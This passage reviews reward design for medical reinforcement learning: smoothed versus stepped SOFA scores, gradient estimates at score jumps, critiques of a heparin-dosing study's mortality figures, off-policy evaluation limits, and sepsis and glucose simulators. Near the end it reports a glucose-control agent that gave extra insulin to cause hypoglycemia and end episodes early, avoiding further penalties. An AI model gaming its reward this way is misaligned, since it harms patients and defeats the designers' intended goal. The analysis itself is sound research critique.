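| Sigmoids of width 2 | +0.15 |
| Sigmoids of width 10 | +0.42 |
| cxSOFA | +0.45 |

SOFA and cxSOFA never rank two platelet counts in opposite orders, but they differ in how much better they score one count than another. This difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. A standard result in utility theory, the mathematics of choice under risk, is that only a linear change of scale is sure to preserve every choice between gambles. Smoothing SOFA's steps is a nonlinear change, so it may alter some of those choices.

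The reversal can also go the other way. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to change a count of 99 to 102 or to 60. The expected reward is +0.5 under SOFA, because the small rise crosses a cut-off and the large fall does not. Under cxSOFA, it is about −0.34.

We can't tell from either set of numbers which choice is clinically right. The cxSOFA answers look more sensible because 99 and 102 are almost the same count, but the step at 100 would reflect a real consequence for the patient if doctors postponed surgery whenever the count fell below 100. The examples also cover only one time step. If counts of 99 usually drift back above 100 by the next day, the SOFA program soon regains the lost point, so the drop counts less against the first treatment.

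### Noise already smooths the steps on average

Platelet counts vary after real treatments. Suppose they scatter with a standard deviation of 5 around 149 or 99 after treatment, and around 102 without it. About 42% of the counts centered on 149 are then above 150 and score zero, so the average SOFA score for that group is 0.58. The average is 1.58 for counts centered on 99 and 1.34 for counts centered on 102. The overall average with treatment is 1.08, which is 0.27 points lower than without it, so with this much noise the treatment also does better on SOFA.

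Averaging over the noise has nearly the same effect as replacing the steps with sigmoids of width 3, which would put treatment ahead by 0.26 points. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use the same effect in robotics by adding random noise to a program's actions, which gives the expected cost a well-defined slope even where the cost itself jumps.

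Wang and colleagues also add noise to the simulated patients' responses in *MedGym*, with variance proportional to the time between decisions. Waiting four times as long therefore doubles the noise's standard deviation and blurs any steps in the score more.

However, noise gives the expected score almost no slope in the middle of a wide band. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected SOFA score falls by 0.074 points per unit increase in platelets at a count of 102, but by less than a millionth of a point at 125. Variation between patients also doesn't smooth the jumps that depend on a drug dose, such as the one at 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Only randomness in the dose itself would do that. On theory alone, smoothing should matter most in wide bands and at dose cut-offs, and less at cut-offs for noisy laboratory values.

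Individual SOFA rewards near a cut-off are still erratic, so a program may need many more records to learn the average.

### How different algorithms use the reward

A stepped score has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, while a smoothed score usually has some slope throughout the range of illness. Many learning algorithms never use that slope. Q-learning, for example, uses the reward's value but not its slope. Deep versions use the slope of the network that estimates the Q-values, but they do not need the slope of the reward.

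All five algorithms in *TECM* belong to this family. If cxSOFA helps them, the benefit has to come from different reward values or from a better description of the patient. The second is possible because the deep-learning programs receive only the organ scores, not the underlying measurements. cxSOFA lets them distinguish a platelet count of 102 from one of 149, which SOFA scores identically. Comparing the two versions therefore mixes the effects of a finer reward and a finer state.

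Smoothing can also make the Q-values easier for a network to learn. When the potential is minus the severity score, potential-based shaping adds the current score to every Q-value, so with SOFA the Q-values jump by one point at a platelet count of 100. A network that receives the raw platelet count has to learn this jump and will probably approximate it with a gradual change, but one that receives the SOFA points can represent the jump easily.

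The speed of learning also depends on how well the score reflects the patient's prospects. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the return expected under the best policy. With that potential, the highest Q-value in every state is zero, and the program can find the best action by looking one step ahead. A smoothed score should therefore speed up learning if differences within a band help predict the patient's outcome, but it may slow learning down if they do not or if the curve misrepresents them.

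Actor-critic methods train an actor to choose treatments and a critic to estimate returns. Some, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), make an action more likely if it did better than the critic estimated. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) explains that this approach handles jumps well because it doesn't need slopes from the environment. But its estimates get noisier as episodes become longer and actions have more dimensions.

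Soft actor-critic (SAC) changes the dose in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. It uses the slope of the critic, which is normally a smooth network, rather than the slope of the reward. A stepped reward can still cause trouble because the critic must estimate from scattered examples how the return changes with the dose. If there are few examples near a cut-off, the network may put the slope in the wrong place.

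A program can also learn by differentiating through a model of the patient. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods, including SAC, that estimate the direction of improvement from sampled returns. By the chain rule, the effect of a dose on a platelet-based reward is

change in reward per unit of dose = −(slope of the score) × (change in platelets per unit of dose)

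Under SOFA, the first factor is zero almost everywhere. A dose that raises the count from 102 to 149 gives the program no signal, even if the patient model predicts the rise perfectly. Smoothing has its clearest theoretical advantage here. The patient models in *MedGym* are neural networks, so a designer could differentiate them. But the algorithms that Wang and colleagues list, including SAC, PPO and several kinds of Q-learning, do not differentiate the patient model.

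### Gradient estimates at a jump

Suh and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the slope of an expected cost. A first-order estimate samples the noise, calculates the slope at each sampled point and averages the results. A zeroth-order estimate, which PPO and similar methods use, needs only the cost's values. It multiplies each value by the noise that produced it, averages the products and divides by the variance of the noise.

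Their simplest example is a single step from 0 to 1. Every sampled slope is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero no matter how many samples are taken. Because the samples all agree, nothing in the data suggests a problem. Yet the expected value rises as the center of the sampling distribution moves toward the step. The zeroth-order estimate of this rise is correct on average, though often noisy.

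The same problem occurs with SOFA. At a platelet count of 102, with a standard deviation of 5, the true slope of the expected score is −0.074 points per unit, but the first-order estimate is zero.

Replacing the jump with a very steep curve does not help much. In this illustration, a straight ramp centered on 100 replaces the platelet step.

| Width of the ramp | Slope on the ramp | Samples that land on it | Slope of the expected score |
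|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a step) | none | 0% | −0.074 |
| 0.2 | −5 | 1.5% | −0.074 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 94% | −0.047 |

With a ramp 0.2 units wide, the first-order estimate is correct on average, but about three-quarters of 20-sample batches contain no point on the ramp, so their estimate is zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with a narrow sigmoid, the building block of a sigmoid SOFA. The wide ramp gives steady estimates, but its slope at 102 is more than a third smaller than the original's, so the program optimizes a noticeably different score.

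Suh and colleagues found that the choice of estimate affected both which solution a program reached and how quickly it got there. In a simulated tennis task, a program that used first-order estimates still missed many balls after training, while one that used zeroth-order estimates learned to return them from a range of starting positions. In a task where one block pushes another, first-order estimates did better when the contact was soft and worse when it was stiff. They proposed mixing the two estimates and relying less on the first-order one where the two disagree.

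Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments and confirmed that first-order estimates fail near deliberate jumps. They then tested three standard robot-control tasks, making the contacts 10 times stiffer in one and 50 times stiffer in another. Weighting the two estimates by their measured variance gave good results without any special test for jumps. Noise in the estimates was a bigger obstacle than bias in those tasks. The jumps in these experiments came from collisions and friction, so the results do not show how often a scoring table would cause errors in a program that learns through a patient model.

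Suh and colleagues suggest starting with a heavily smoothed simulator and making it more realistic during training. A designer could do the same with a sigmoid SOFA by starting with wide curves and gradually narrowing them. If the final curves are close to the original steps, the program ends up optimizing a score that doctors recognize, but its first-order estimates become unreliable again late in training.

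## Comparisons on hospital records

In *TECM*, Liu and colleagues tested smoothing on hospital records by training the same algorithms with SOFA and with cxSOFA.

### The heparin experiment

The programs chose doses of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for patients with sepsis after surgery. The data came from 5,896 patients in MIMIC-IV and eICU, two public databases of American intensive care records. The 4,012 patients who had abdominal surgery were split into training (80%) and validation (20%) groups. The other 1,884 had different operations and formed an external test group.

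Liu and colleagues divided the records into four-hour steps and sorted heparin into five dose levels: none, up to 1.38, up to 1.88, up to 3.5, and above 3.5 units per kilogram per hour.

Four deep-learning algorithms were each trained with a difference reward based on each score. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, and double DQN (DDQN) corrects for DQN's tendency to overestimate them. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions similar to those in the records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the records. A simpler Q-learning program used only the SOFA total, with no cxSOFA version.

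To evaluate a policy, they selected the recorded episodes in which the doctors' dose matched the recommended one more than 70% of the time, then calculated mortality and average hospital stay for those episodes.

| Algorithm | Mortality, SOFA | Mortality, cxSOFA | Stay in days, SOFA | Stay in days, cxSOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.37% | 1.13% | 10.18 | 8.08 |
| DDQN | 1.26% | 1.07% | 8.02 | 9.85 |
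| BCQ | 1.26% | 0.94% | 10.89 | 10.55 |
| CQL | 1.17% | 0.74% | 9.92 | 9.42 |
| Simple Q-learning | 1.35% | – | 10.45 | – |
| Actual treatment | 1.83% | 1.83% | 11.11 | 11.11 |

Mortality was lower with cxSOFA for all four algorithms (p = 0.0489 for DQN, 0.0467 for DDQN, 0.0254 for BCQ and 0.0125 for CQL). A standard correction for four comparisons sets the significance threshold at 0.0125, which only CQL meets. Hospital stays were shorter with cxSOFA for three algorithms but nearly two days longer for DDQN.

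With SOFA, each of the four algorithms already achieved 60% to 75% of the apparent improvement over the doctors that it achieved with cxSOFA. With CQL, for example, mortality was 0.66 percentage points below the actual rate using SOFA and 1.09 points below it using cxSOFA. The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of score. Switching from DQN to CQL with SOFA lowered mortality by 0.20 points, and switching from SOFA to cxSOFA with DQN lowered it by 0.24.

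Even if the differences are real, they can't be credited to the smoothed reward alone, because cxSOFA also replaced SOFA in the patient description. Separating the two effects would take four versions of each program, including one with SOFA in the patient description and cxSOFA as the reward and one with the reverse. Errors in the printed cxSOFA formulas also leave some doubt about which function the programs learned from.

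The results give a single figure for each program, with no spread across training runs. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* found that changing only the random seed, the starting point for a program's random choices, could significantly change the sepsis policy it learned. Some of the differences between SOFA and cxSOFA could therefore be due to the seeds. The results also don't include how often the two versions recommended different doses, which would be the most direct evidence on whether smoothing changes treatment.

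### Why the mortality is so low

A mortality of 1.83% is surprisingly low for patients with sepsis. The paper's baseline table gives a 90-day mortality of 22.5% for MIMIC-IV and 14.7% for eICU. Some of those patients presumably died after discharge, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. *Early prophylactic anticoagulation with heparin alleviates mortality in critically ill patients*, a study of 6,646 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, found that 14.7% of those given early heparin died in the hospital, compared with 20.0% of those not given it.

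The baseline table may also describe a different group of patients. Its percentages imply about 560 patients from MIMIC-IV and 1,870 from eICU, but the text reports 3,879 and 133 abdominal surgery patients.

The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues counted segments of records instead of patients. They say they split extremely long records into segments, and only the last segment of a dying patient's record can end in death. Combining the two columns of the baseline table gives a mortality of about 16%, so an average of nine segments per patient would lower it to 1.83%. That average is high if they split only the longest records, but fewer segments would be needed if they also left out deaths after discharge.

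The p-values also suggest that the tests used segments. In an ordinary test of two proportions, a difference between 1.17% and 0.74% needs about 6,400 episodes in each group to give a p-value of 0.0125, and the DDQN difference would need about 25,000. The study had only 5,896 patients, with about 800 in the validation set. The paper doesn't state what its t-tests compared, so they may have used repeated runs or some other unit. But if they used segments, the p-values are too small, because segments from the same patient are not independent.

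### Patients who happened to match

Comparing patients whose treatment matched a policy with other patients can mislead, because doctors choose doses based on how ill the patient is. A doctor may stop heparin when a patient starts bleeding or is close to death. If the policy recommends continuing it, that patient's final segment will not match the policy, and the death will not be counted in the policy's results.

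Suppose 18 of 1,000 segments end in death, and doctors stopped heparin in 12 of those 18 and in 200 of the others. A policy that always recommends the usual dose matches the remaining 788 segments, which include 6 deaths. Its mortality appears to be 0.76%, compared with 1.8% overall, even though no patient's treatment has changed.

Some evidence of this kind of selection comes from MIMIC-IV. *Impact of early heparin therapy on outcomes in patients with solid malignancy* compared 683 cancer patients with sepsis who received heparin within a day of entering intensive care with 829 who did not. The typical SOFA score was 5 in the heparin group and 6 in the other group. But more of the heparin group needed mechanical ventilation, so the bias may not always run in the same direction.

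Randomized trials give another reason to doubt the CQL figures, which suggest that better heparin dosing could reduce deaths by 60%. *Longitudinal sepsis-induced coagulopathy score trajectories and mortality* cites a 2024 review by Totoki and colleagues of three trials with 426 patients. Heparin reduced the risk of death by 14%, with a confidence interval from a 40% reduction to a 24% increase. The trials tested whether to give heparin, not how to adjust the dose, but a 60% reduction from adjusting the dose would exceed even the optimistic end of that range.

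The 70% threshold also affects which patients count. Liu and colleagues tried thresholds from 50% to 90% but reported the mortality comparison only at 70%. Results at the other thresholds would show whether cxSOFA's advantage depends on the threshold.

### The treatment effect comparison matrix

Liu and colleagues also introduced the treatment effect comparison matrix, which gives the paper its name. It compares what a program recommends with what doctors did in "good" and "bad" episodes. An episode is good if at least a chosen percentage of its steps, such as 70%, earned a good reward.

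For each step, the method finds the program's best action, which has the highest Q-value, and its worst action, which has the lowest. It measures how similar each is to the doctor's dose using

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.25 × difference in dose levels)

Identical doses have a similarity of 1, doses one level apart have 0.8, and doses at opposite ends of the scale have 0.5. The method then sorts the episodes by whether the doctors' treatment was closer to the program's best or worst actions, and multiplies the average similarity in each group by the share of steps that fit to get the four entries of the matrix. A good program's best actions should resemble good treatment, and its worst actions should resemble bad treatment.

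| Program with cxSOFA | Best actions, good treatment | Best actions, bad treatment | Worst actions, good treatment | Worst actions, bad treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| DDQN | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| BCQ | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| CQL | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

CQL has the largest gap between good and bad treatment for its best actions, at 0.46, while BCQ has the largest gap for its worst actions, at 0.36. Because the two gaps rank the methods differently, a combined measure can be used to choose between them, and CQL scores higher on it, by 2.73 to 2.36. The measure as printed omits the similarity between the best actions and bad treatment, presumably by mistake. With it included, CQL would still score higher, by about 3.13 to 2.73.

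The matrix can't show whether cxSOFA is a better reward than SOFA. The score used as the reward also determines which episodes count as good, so changing the score changes both the program and the test. A program trained to lower cxSOFA should act like the doctors whose patients' cxSOFA fell, whether or not those patients were more likely to survive.

Liu and colleagues also used the matrix to decide when to stop training. They chose among versions of each program using the validation data, and they say the mortality comparison used "validation test datasets." If the same patients were used for both, the reported results would be somewhat optimistic.

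### Other rewards tested on patient records

*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, by Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, compares two rewards that differ much more than SOFA and cxSOFA do. It used 20,496 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database. One program had a reward based only on 90-day survival. The other also received a penalty whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg, and this penalty is itself a stepped reward.

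The lower confidence limit for the estimated value was 88.64 with the pressure penalty and 86.01 without it. For patients with low blood pressure, adding the penalty led the program to recommend less fluid and choose high vasopressor doses more often.

Drudi and colleagues point out that the program with the penalty did better even though its reward was harsher. A penalty can only lower a policy's return, so the same policy would score at least as well on survival alone, which makes this comparison more informative than most comparisons across rewards. But a lower confidence limit depends on both the average of an estimate and its uncertainty, and a gap of 2.6 on a scale of this size could come from a difference in either.

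*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compared three rewards, which it labels 3.0, 3.0+ and 4.0, alone and in combination.

| Reward | Estimated value | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| 3.0+ | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| 4.0 | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| 3.0 and 3.0+ | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| 3.0 and 4.0 | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| 3.0+ and 4.0 | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All three | 0.155 | 12.2% |
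| Clinicians | −0.029 | 14.5% |

The best pair of rewards includes 3.0+, which is the worst reward on its own, and adding the remaining reward to that pair makes the result worse. The effect of one part of a reward evidently depends on the other parts, so a smoothed SOFA term might help in one design and do nothing in another.

The mortality column adds little to the value column, since the two rank the policies in almost the same order. The study also plots average Q-values against patient mortality and finds that higher values go with lower mortality. *DeepEN* (2025), which recommends tube feeding for critically ill patients, explicitly converts returns into expected mortality. It uses recorded patients to draw a curve relating the two, then reads each new policy's expected mortality off that curve.

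Such a curve puts policies on a scale that doctors understand, but it assumes that a higher return means the same thing under a new policy as it did under the doctors' treatment. If healthier patients start with lower severity scores, have higher returns and survive more often, the curve will link higher returns to better survival even if no treatment made any difference. A policy with a high estimated return would then seem to save lives.

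*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* avoided converting returns. A language model read discharge summaries and rated each patient's course from 1 to 5. A second model used these ratings to learn a step-by-step reward that ranked better-rated courses above worse ones. The team then trained the same algorithm, with the same settings, on this reward and on three standard ones. The standard rewards used survival alone, SOFA with lactate, and NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated from vital signs. The records covered 25,370 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV.

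To compare the four policies, the team measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and tested whether patients with larger differences did worse. They adjusted for age, initial SOFA score and several other measures of illness. The coefficient for mortality was 0.48 for the learned reward and about 0.50 for both survival alone and SOFA with lactate. Agreement with the learned-reward policy had the strongest association with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock. The ranking of the policies was the same in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, but the associations were weaker.

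Adding SOFA and lactate to a survival reward therefore made almost no difference to the mortality result. Replacing SOFA with a smoothed version is a smaller change, so this method would probably not detect its effect on mortality.

The method also has a weakness similar to that of the matching comparison. Because the sickest patients get the highest doses, disagreement with a policy that favors low doses will predict death even if the policy is poor. Adjusting for illness at the start does not fully account for later deterioration. The team tested a policy of random doses as a check and found only weak associations, but a policy that always gave the lowest dose would have been a tougher test.

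### How far off-policy evaluation can separate rewards

Off-policy evaluation could compare policies trained with SOFA and cxSOFA by estimating survival under each, but the estimates may be too unreliable to detect a small difference.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared three rewards on sepsis records from MIMIC-III: survival alone, the 2017 SOFA-and-lactate formula, and NEWS2. They ran 17,550 evaluations across these rewards, ten policies, nine measures, 13 groups of patients and five random seeds. With NEWS2, DQN did best most often, and with survival alone, CQL did. With the SOFA reward, every reinforcement-learning program did best less often than a program that imitated the doctors.

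The table gives some of their results for NEWS2. Weighted importance sampling rescales the patients' weights to add up to 1, and the doubly robust method combines such weights with a learned model of returns. Both methods estimate the same quantity, and values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the highest dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
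| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |

The doctors' actual return was −4.39, so random dosing appears to do better than they did on both estimates. It also scores higher than CQL on both. Always giving the highest dose looks worse than the doctors' treatment on one estimate and excellent on the other. An evaluation that ranks random doses above the doctors' choices isn't reliable enough to distinguish SOFA from cxSOFA.

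The form of the reward also affected the evaluation. With the survival and SOFA rewards, Luo and colleagues found the largest errors where the learned model predicted high returns. They took this as a sign that the model was failing to capture the large final reward or penalty. NEWS2 did not show this pattern, which they attributed to its "smoother" reward, meaning that its rewards stayed within a narrow range. NEWS2 is still a stepped score, so this isn't evidence for replacing steps with curves.

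### When the reward contains the patient's prognosis

A reward can also make a policy look better without changing any patient's outcome. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied clot-preventing drugs in 44,894 Korean stroke patients and compared 14 reward designs. The standard reward was based mainly on each patient's disability three months after the stroke. Another added a penalty if the stroke severity score rose by at least four points within 72 hours.

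Rhee suspected that these rewards mostly reflected how ill the patients were at the start. Rhee tested this by predicting each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment and subtracting the prediction from the reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors |
|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 |
| The same, with prognosis removed from the final outcome | −0.0065 |
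| The same, with prognosis removed from both parts | +0.0025 |

The gain had a p-value of 0.0002 with the early-worsening penalty and 0.291 after prognosis was removed from both parts. An analyst who stopped at the second row, before that adjustment, would have concluded that adding a clinical score to the reward had produced a better policy.

Removing the predicted outcome may also remove some of the real effect of treatment, up to 27% of it in one estimate. Rhee treats this removal as a check on the result, not a correction. The study had only two decision points, and the patient's description barely changed between them, so it is a poor guide to sepsis treatment over several days.

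SOFA rewards could have the same problem. A level reward includes the patient's initial severity at every step. A difference reward subtracts the starting score, but a patient who starts at 14 can improve by more points than one who starts at 3. Smoothing doesn't remove either link to initial severity, and it could strengthen one if the curve is steepest at the sickest patients' scores.

### Too few comparable patients

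Off-policy evaluation depends on finding patients who received the treatment a policy recommends and who are otherwise similar to those who did not. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) tested whether sepsis records meet this requirement, using the common design with 25 actions and up to 18 four-hour steps. Once patients are weighted by the probability of their treatment, groups that received different treatments should have similar characteristics.

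The spread of the weighted measurements differed enormously between treatment groups by the fourth step, or by the fifth with fluids alone. Spear and colleagues concluded that the existing studies may be biased, or that the usual checks may be too noisy over so many steps to show whether they are. Either way, they argue, the studies cannot be considered statistically robust.

In Rhee's stroke data, importance sampling had an effective sample size of only 0.21%, or about 94 of the 44,894 patients. With 94 patients and a mortality of 15%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. By comparison, the difference between CQL with SOFA and CQL with cxSOFA was 0.43 points. Fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the returns of a fixed policy with a separate model, doesn't need importance weights, but it relies on the model being right about treatments that few patients received.

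*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) shows how much that assumption matters. It examined ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that turns MIMIC-III records into a fixed model of patients so that researchers can calculate the value of any policy exactly. The records contain too little information about some actions, so the benchmark needs a rule for what happens when a policy chooses one. By default, it gives such an action the average effect of the better-documented actions in the same state. With this rule, random treatment has a value of 0.780, almost the same as the doctors' 0.782. If such an action ends the episode instead, the values drop to 0.008 for random treatment and 0.416 for the doctors.

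The paper proposes reporting a range of values for each policy and calling one policy better only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Two policies that differ only because one learned from a smoothed score may well have overlapping ranges. Researchers could still compare the policies on these records by giving both programs the same raw measurements, training each with several seeds, and counting how often their recommended doses differ. This doesn't require estimating what would have happened to the patients. If the doses from the SOFA and cxSOFA programs differ no more often than those from two SOFA programs trained with different seeds, smoothing has had no detectable effect on the treatment learned.

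## Experiments with simulated patients

A researcher can give a simulated patient a treatment that no doctor chose, then reset the patient to the same starting point and try another. The researcher can therefore test two programs with different rewards on identical patients under identical random noise. Hospital records never allow this, and a researcher using them has to search for patients whose recorded treatment happened to match the program's choice.

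However, these experiments show what a reward leads a program to do only under the treatment effects built into the simulator, and they can't establish that those effects are real. If a simulator exaggerates how much fluid lowers lactate, programs trained in it will tend to give too much fluid, whatever their reward.

### MedGym

Wang and colleagues built *MedGym*'s sepsis simulator from MIMIC-III records, fitting a separate model to each of 770 patients. Each model tracks oxygen saturation, arterial oxygen pressure, bilirubin, the coma score, urine output and lactate. Equations describe roughly how these measurements affect one another and respond to treatment, and a neural network corrects the equations to fit the patient's record. The program sets the inspired oxygen, vasopressor dose and fluid rate on continuous scales. It makes 20 decisions in 96 hours, either every 4.8 hours or at times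 it chooses.

The reward is a sigmoid version of SOFA used as a level reward, with a separate vasopressor penalty. The paper calls this reward discrete in one passage, but the definition replaces every cut-off with a sigmoid.

The main experiment tested how much a program gains from training on patients similar to the one it will treat. Individual programs trained on the test patient's own model, cluster programs on a model of ten similar patients, and population programs on a model of 100 patients. The programs used a version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which changes the policy in small steps. This version also penalizes breaches of safety limits, including lactate of 4 mmol/L or more. The table gives averages for 70 test patients.

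| Training | SOFA, equal intervals | SOFA, chosen times | Time with lactate below 4, equal intervals | Time with lactate below 4, chosen times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 6.41 | 6.20 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Cluster | 7.23 | 7.16 | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Population | 7.96 | 7.45 | 89.2% | 89.4% |

Individual training lowered the average score by 1.3 to 1.6 points compared with population training. Wang and colleagues treat this reduction as an upper bound, because nobody has a fitted model of a new patient when treatment begins. Choosing the times lowered the score by 0.07 to 0.51 points, but each policy came from a single training run.

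The SOFA columns nearly repeat the reward. These programs trained without discounting, so the return over 96 hours is −96 times the average score, minus the vasopressor penalty. A low average therefore shows that a program optimized its reward well, but it is weaker evidence that the patient is better off. Survival can't show whether patients are better off either, because the model includes no deaths and every episode lasts the full 96 hours.

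Lactate is a more independent check because it isn't part of SOFA. With individual training and chosen times, soft actor-critic (SAC) reached an average score of 5.39, about a point better than the TRPO program with equal intervals. But its patients spent 9.3 hours at or above the lactate limit, compared with 2.4 hours for TRPO. SAC trained without the lactate penalty, which may explain the difference. A few patients with very high lactate also dominate both averages.

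Bilirubin matters very little in these results because it was nearly constant during many stays. A constant liver score adds the same amount to every policy's return, so *MedGym* is poorly suited to testing a badly fitted bilirubin curve.

### One patient and eight programs

In their companion study of treatment timing, Wang and colleagues used a model of one representative patient and the same kind of reward. They compared four algorithms, each with decisions at equal intervals and at times the program chose. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) and its variant PCPO enforce a lactate limit during training, while SAC and TRPO do not. The results below are for eight decisions in 96 hours. A run counts as safe if lactate stays below 8.5 mmol/L after the first 20 hours.

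| Algorithm | SOFA, equal intervals | SOFA, chosen times | Safe runs, equal intervals | Safe runs, chosen times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8.15 | 7.85 | 0.6% | 100% |
| PCPO | 8.06 | 7.92 | 4.6% | 99.6% |
| TRPO | 8.08 | 8.59 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| SAC | 8.25 | 8.92 | 0% | 25.8% |

With PCPO, choosing the times improved the SOFA score by only 0.14 points but raised the share of safe runs from 4.6% to 99.6%. Comparing SOFA scores alone would have missed almost all of this difference. Wang and colleagues call the differences in SOFA modest and say it is unclear whether they matter clinically. They also acknowledge that the lactate threshold is permissive, since levels above 4 mmol/L already carry a much higher risk of death.

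They trained one policy per method and tested it with five random seeds. The small spreads they report, such as 7.85 ± 0.03 for CPO, therefore do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

### What the simulated drugs do

The sepsis equations in both studies show how a simulator's assumptions can shape a policy. Doctors give vasopressors to raise blood pressure, but blood pressure is not among the six measurements. In the equations, a higher vasopressor dose raises lactate, reduces urine output and has no direct benefit. The neural network could add a benefit if the patient's record suggested one. Otherwise, the simulated effects favor avoiding the drug, even without the reward's penalty for using it.

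In the timing study, the CPO programs with 12 decisions kept the vasopressor dose close to zero. This may be a sensible policy for the simulated patient, but it isn't evidence that real patients with sepsis need less of the drug. It also keeps the dose at the bottom of its range, where the first small dose affects the sigmoid and stepped scores very differently.

Comparing a model's predictions with the patient's record is only a partial test of the model. For one test patient in *MedGym*, the normalized squared error was 0.31 for the individual model, 0.78 for the cluster model and 0.85 for the population model. On the usual definition, a model that always predicted the average would score 1. But the individual model had trained on the record it was predicting. Even a perfect match would cover only the treatment the patient received, and Wang and colleagues warn that matching the record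 can't validate the model's response to other treatments.

### No stepped score for comparison

Neither study trained the same algorithms on a stepped score for comparison, so their results do not measure the effect of smoothing. They show that several algorithms can learn from a sigmoid SOFA in these simulators, but the same algorithms might have done equally well with a stepped SOFA.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, may seem to complete the comparison. It also used CPO and MIMIC-III, with a reward of 1 divided by the SOFA score. Its program intensified treatment in 45% of the situations where low oxygen saturation or urine output called for it, compared with 88% for CPO with chosen times in the timing study.

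The reward is one of many differences between the two studies. Yan and colleagues used 18,923 hospital stays instead of one patient, a different patient model, and only two treatments. In the timing study, the rate ranged from 1% to 88% even though every program had the same smooth reward. Taking the reciprocal of SOFA also changes the goal: a fall from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while a fall from 10 to 9 adds only 0.011.

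An agent might learn better from a stepped score in these simulators than the theory of jumps suggests, because the reward accumulates continuously between decisions. Suppose one dose brings a patient's urine output above a cut-off after one hour and another dose does so after three. With a stepped score, the patient spends two more hours at a score one point lower under the first dose, so the return is higher by 2. The reward therefore changes gradually with the dose, even though the score jumps. This doesn't help if the patient never crosses a cut-off. It also doesn't smooth the vasopressor component, because the dose stays fixed between decisions.

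### Stepped and smooth rewards for blood glucose

Diabetes researchers have made more direct comparisons. Many use the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted for testing insulin-dosing strategies. They usually measure success by time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a form of deep Q-learning in this simulator. Every five minutes, the program stopped the background insulin or set it to between half and twice the patient's usual rate. They tried several reward functions and chose one, aiming to maximize time in range and minimize hypoglycemia (dangerously low glucose).

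Time in range alone would have been a poor basis for that choice because it counts readings of 60 and 190 mg/dL as equally bad, although the low reading is more urgent.

Zhu and colleagues used a reward that combines steps and slopes. It is 1 between 90 and 140 mg/dL and 0.1 in the rest of the target range of 70 to 180. Above 180 it falls in a straight line from −0.4 to −1 at 300, and below 70 it falls from −0.6 to −1 at 30. A rise from 139 to 141 lowers the reward by 0.9, while a rise from 181 to 300 lowers it by only about 0.6. The slopes give the program some guidance when glucose is badly out of range, but the largest jumps are at healthy levels. Ten virtual adults treated by the program with insulin alone spent 80.9% of the time in range, compared with 77.6% under a standard insulin regimen. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the whole dosing method differed.

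In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Ian Fox and colleagues compared the smooth Magni risk with two other rewards, one for time in range and one based on distance from a target glucose level. The Magni risk worked best and led to less hypoglycemia. They attribute this to its heavier penalty for low readings. Distance from a target also changes continuously, so smoothness alone can't explain the result.

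*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) gives stronger evidence that steps can hinder learning. The researchers tested a binary reward, which depends only on whether glucose is in range. It gave too little information at high glucose levels, where a fall from 300 to 200 mg/dL does not change the reward, and the program sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. Yet the policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes time in range, at least without discounting, so a program that leaves glucose high when it could lower it has failed to learn to maximize its reward.

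Smooth rewards can fail too. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* used the negative of a smooth risk index as a level reward in the simulator *simglucose*. Episodes ended when glucose fell below 70 or rose above 350 mg/dL. The program learned to inject extra insulin, which caused hypoglycemia and ended the episode before more penalties accumulated. A reward of 1 in range and 0 outside would not create this incentive, because it is never negative. Comparing the two rewards would therefore mix the effect of smoothing with the effect of the reward's sign.

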